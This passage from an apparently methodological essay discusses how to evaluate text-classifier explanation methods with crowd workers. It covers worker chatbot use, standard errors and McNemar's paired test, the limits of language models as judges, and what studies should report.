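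These studies mostly concern written answers, whereas many experiments on explanations ask workers to click a label. Workers probably use chatbots less in those experiments, because consulting one takes longer than clicking. But workers who use chatbots for written answers may click carelessly. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 67.4% of suspected language-model users answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly, compared with 90.9% of the others. The chatbots that Xu and Malkin tried all answered it correctly, so the suspected users who got it wrong had probably answered it themselves without paying much attention.

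In forward prediction, workers who ignore the explanation make good and bad methods look more alike. Suppose attentive workers would score 20 points higher with one method than with another. That gap shrinks to 18.2 points if 9% of workers give the same answers whatever the explanation, and to 3.3 points if 83.7% do. The problem can be worse in a rating task, because if workers use a chatbot to answer, the researcher may end up measuring which explanations the chatbot rates highly rather than which ones people prefer.

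Xu and Malkin tried two ways to keep participants from using AI, and both had problems. On Prolific, they flagged none of the 50 participants whom they had asked not to use AI, but they had flagged only four of 50 without the request, so the difference could be chance. On MTurk, they disabled copying and pasting, and 29.4% of participants gave irrelevant or one-word answers to open questions. Choosing a better platform may help more. In the basic survey, 40.8% of MTurk participants had closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific. If these were the same few people, their votes wouldn't be independent, and a majority vote among them would be weak evidence.

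### Differences that may be chance

Even perfectly honest workers judge only a sample of texts. If they recognise 80 out of 100 texts with a given method, the standard error of that score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100}} = 0.04$$

or 4 percentage points. Another random sample of 100 texts could easily give a score anywhere from 72% to 88%. If a researcher tests a second, similar method on different texts, the standard error of the gap between them is 5.7 points, so the gap must exceed about 11 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

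Most studies show the same texts under every method, which allows a more sensitive comparison. A text's difficulty affects both methods' scores in the same direction, so it reveals little about which method is better. McNemar's test, the standard paired test for yes-or-no results, uses only the texts on which the two methods had different results. If the methods were equally good, each of these texts would be equally likely to favour either one.

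For example, when Lu and colleagues showed 20 words of each film review, workers recognised 87 of 100 reviews with Integrated Gradients and 81 with attention averaged over all layers. Those totals are consistent with both of these invented breakdowns:

| Reviews that workers recognised | Breakdown 1 | Breakdown 2 |
|---|---|---|
| With both methods | 81 | 70 |
| With Integrated Gradients only | 6 | 17 |
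| With attention only | 0 | 11 |
| With neither | 13 | 2 |
| Paired test, two-sided p-value | 0.03 | 0.35 |

In the first breakdown, all six differing reviews favour Integrated Gradients, and the chance of six coin tosses all landing the same way is about 3%. In the second, a split of 17 to 11 is unremarkable. The totals alone therefore can't show whether the six-point gap is meaningful. Lu and colleagues published the results for individual texts, so anyone can run the test. (The overall scores in their paper combine five word counts for the same texts, so the 4-point standard error doesn't apply to them directly.)

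Detecting a small difference between two explanation methods requires many texts. If the methods give different results on 15% of texts, a study needs about 470 texts for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of five percentage points. Comparing many methods also makes false alarms more likely. Eight methods form 28 pairs, so if all eight were equally good, a researcher who tested every pair at the 5% level would expect one or two significant differences by chance.

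Collecting more answers per text helps less than it seems to, because answers about the same text are related. In Nguyen's experiment on film reviews, each method received 1,620 answers about only 162 reviews. For a score near 80%, the standard error would be 1 percentage point if all the answers were independent and 3.1 points if everyone who saw the same review agreed. The true figure is probably between the two. Answers from the same worker are also related, since some people are more careful than others or give higher ratings throughout. An analysis should allow for both relationships, as the two heatmap studies did.

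### Language models as judges

A language model could judge thousands of explanations cheaply, which would solve the problem of small samples. Before replacing people with a model, researchers usually check how often its judgements agree with theirs. This is the right check for ratings meant to measure plausibility. But even perfect agreement would not show whether the explanations are faithful, because a language model that sees only the text, the label and the explanation has no more information than a crowd worker about what the classifier relied on.

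A high rate of agreement can also hide a bias towards one method. Suppose people accept 70 of 100 explanations from each of two methods, and the language model agrees with them on 90% of each set. If all its disagreements favour the first method, it accepts 80 explanations from that method and 60 from the other, a 20-point lead where people rated the two equally. Researchers should therefore compare the model with people separately for each method, and measure how often people agree with one another.

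Five answers from the same model are not five independent opinions. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected language-model answers were more similar to one another than the other participants' answers were, averaging 0.535 versus 0.347 on a measure where identical texts score 1. If a model is consistently biased toward emotional words, a majority vote among its answers will preserve that bias.

In forward prediction, a language model's guesses are evidence about an explanation only if the explanation changes them. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* found that this doesn't always happen. A basic control is to have the model also guess with no explanation and with one taken from a different text. If its accuracy hardly changes, it isn't using the explanations. If the original explanation does improve accuracy, label leakage could still be the cause, as it could with human participants.

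Language models also can't show whether people will understand a particular display. For example, giving a language model a list of words and scores doesn't test how readers will interpret those scores shown as shades of red.

### What a study needs to report

Other researchers can check a crowdsourcing result only if they know exactly what the workers saw and did. When Xu and Malkin looked for a published survey on privacy or security to repeat, they found that some papers omitted part of the questionnaire and many lacked results for individual questions. A study of explanations should report at least the following:

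- **The task:** the full instructions, a screenshot, the number of highlighted words and what counted as a right answer.
- **The explanations:** the settings of each method, such as the number of altered copies for LIME, and whether it explained the predicted label or the true one.
- **The texts:** how the researchers chose them and how many the classifier got wrong.
- **The workers:** the platform, the dates, the pay, any screening and whether they could read the language well. Lu and colleagues, for instance, used a Japanese platform to judge English texts.
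- **Exclusions:** the rules, whether the researchers set them in advance and how many answers they removed for each method.
- **Language models:** what the instructions said about using them, how the researchers looked for signs of use and what they did with suspected answers.
- **Controls:** results for random highlights and for no explanation.
- **Uncertainty:** confidence intervals, the number of comparisons and a paired test where the methods share texts.

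The most useful addition is a file with every individual answer, labelled with the text, the method and an anonymous worker code. Other researchers can then rerun the tests, apply different exclusion rules or see whether a few workers produced the result. They also need the explanations, so they can compute AOPC on exactly what the workers saw.
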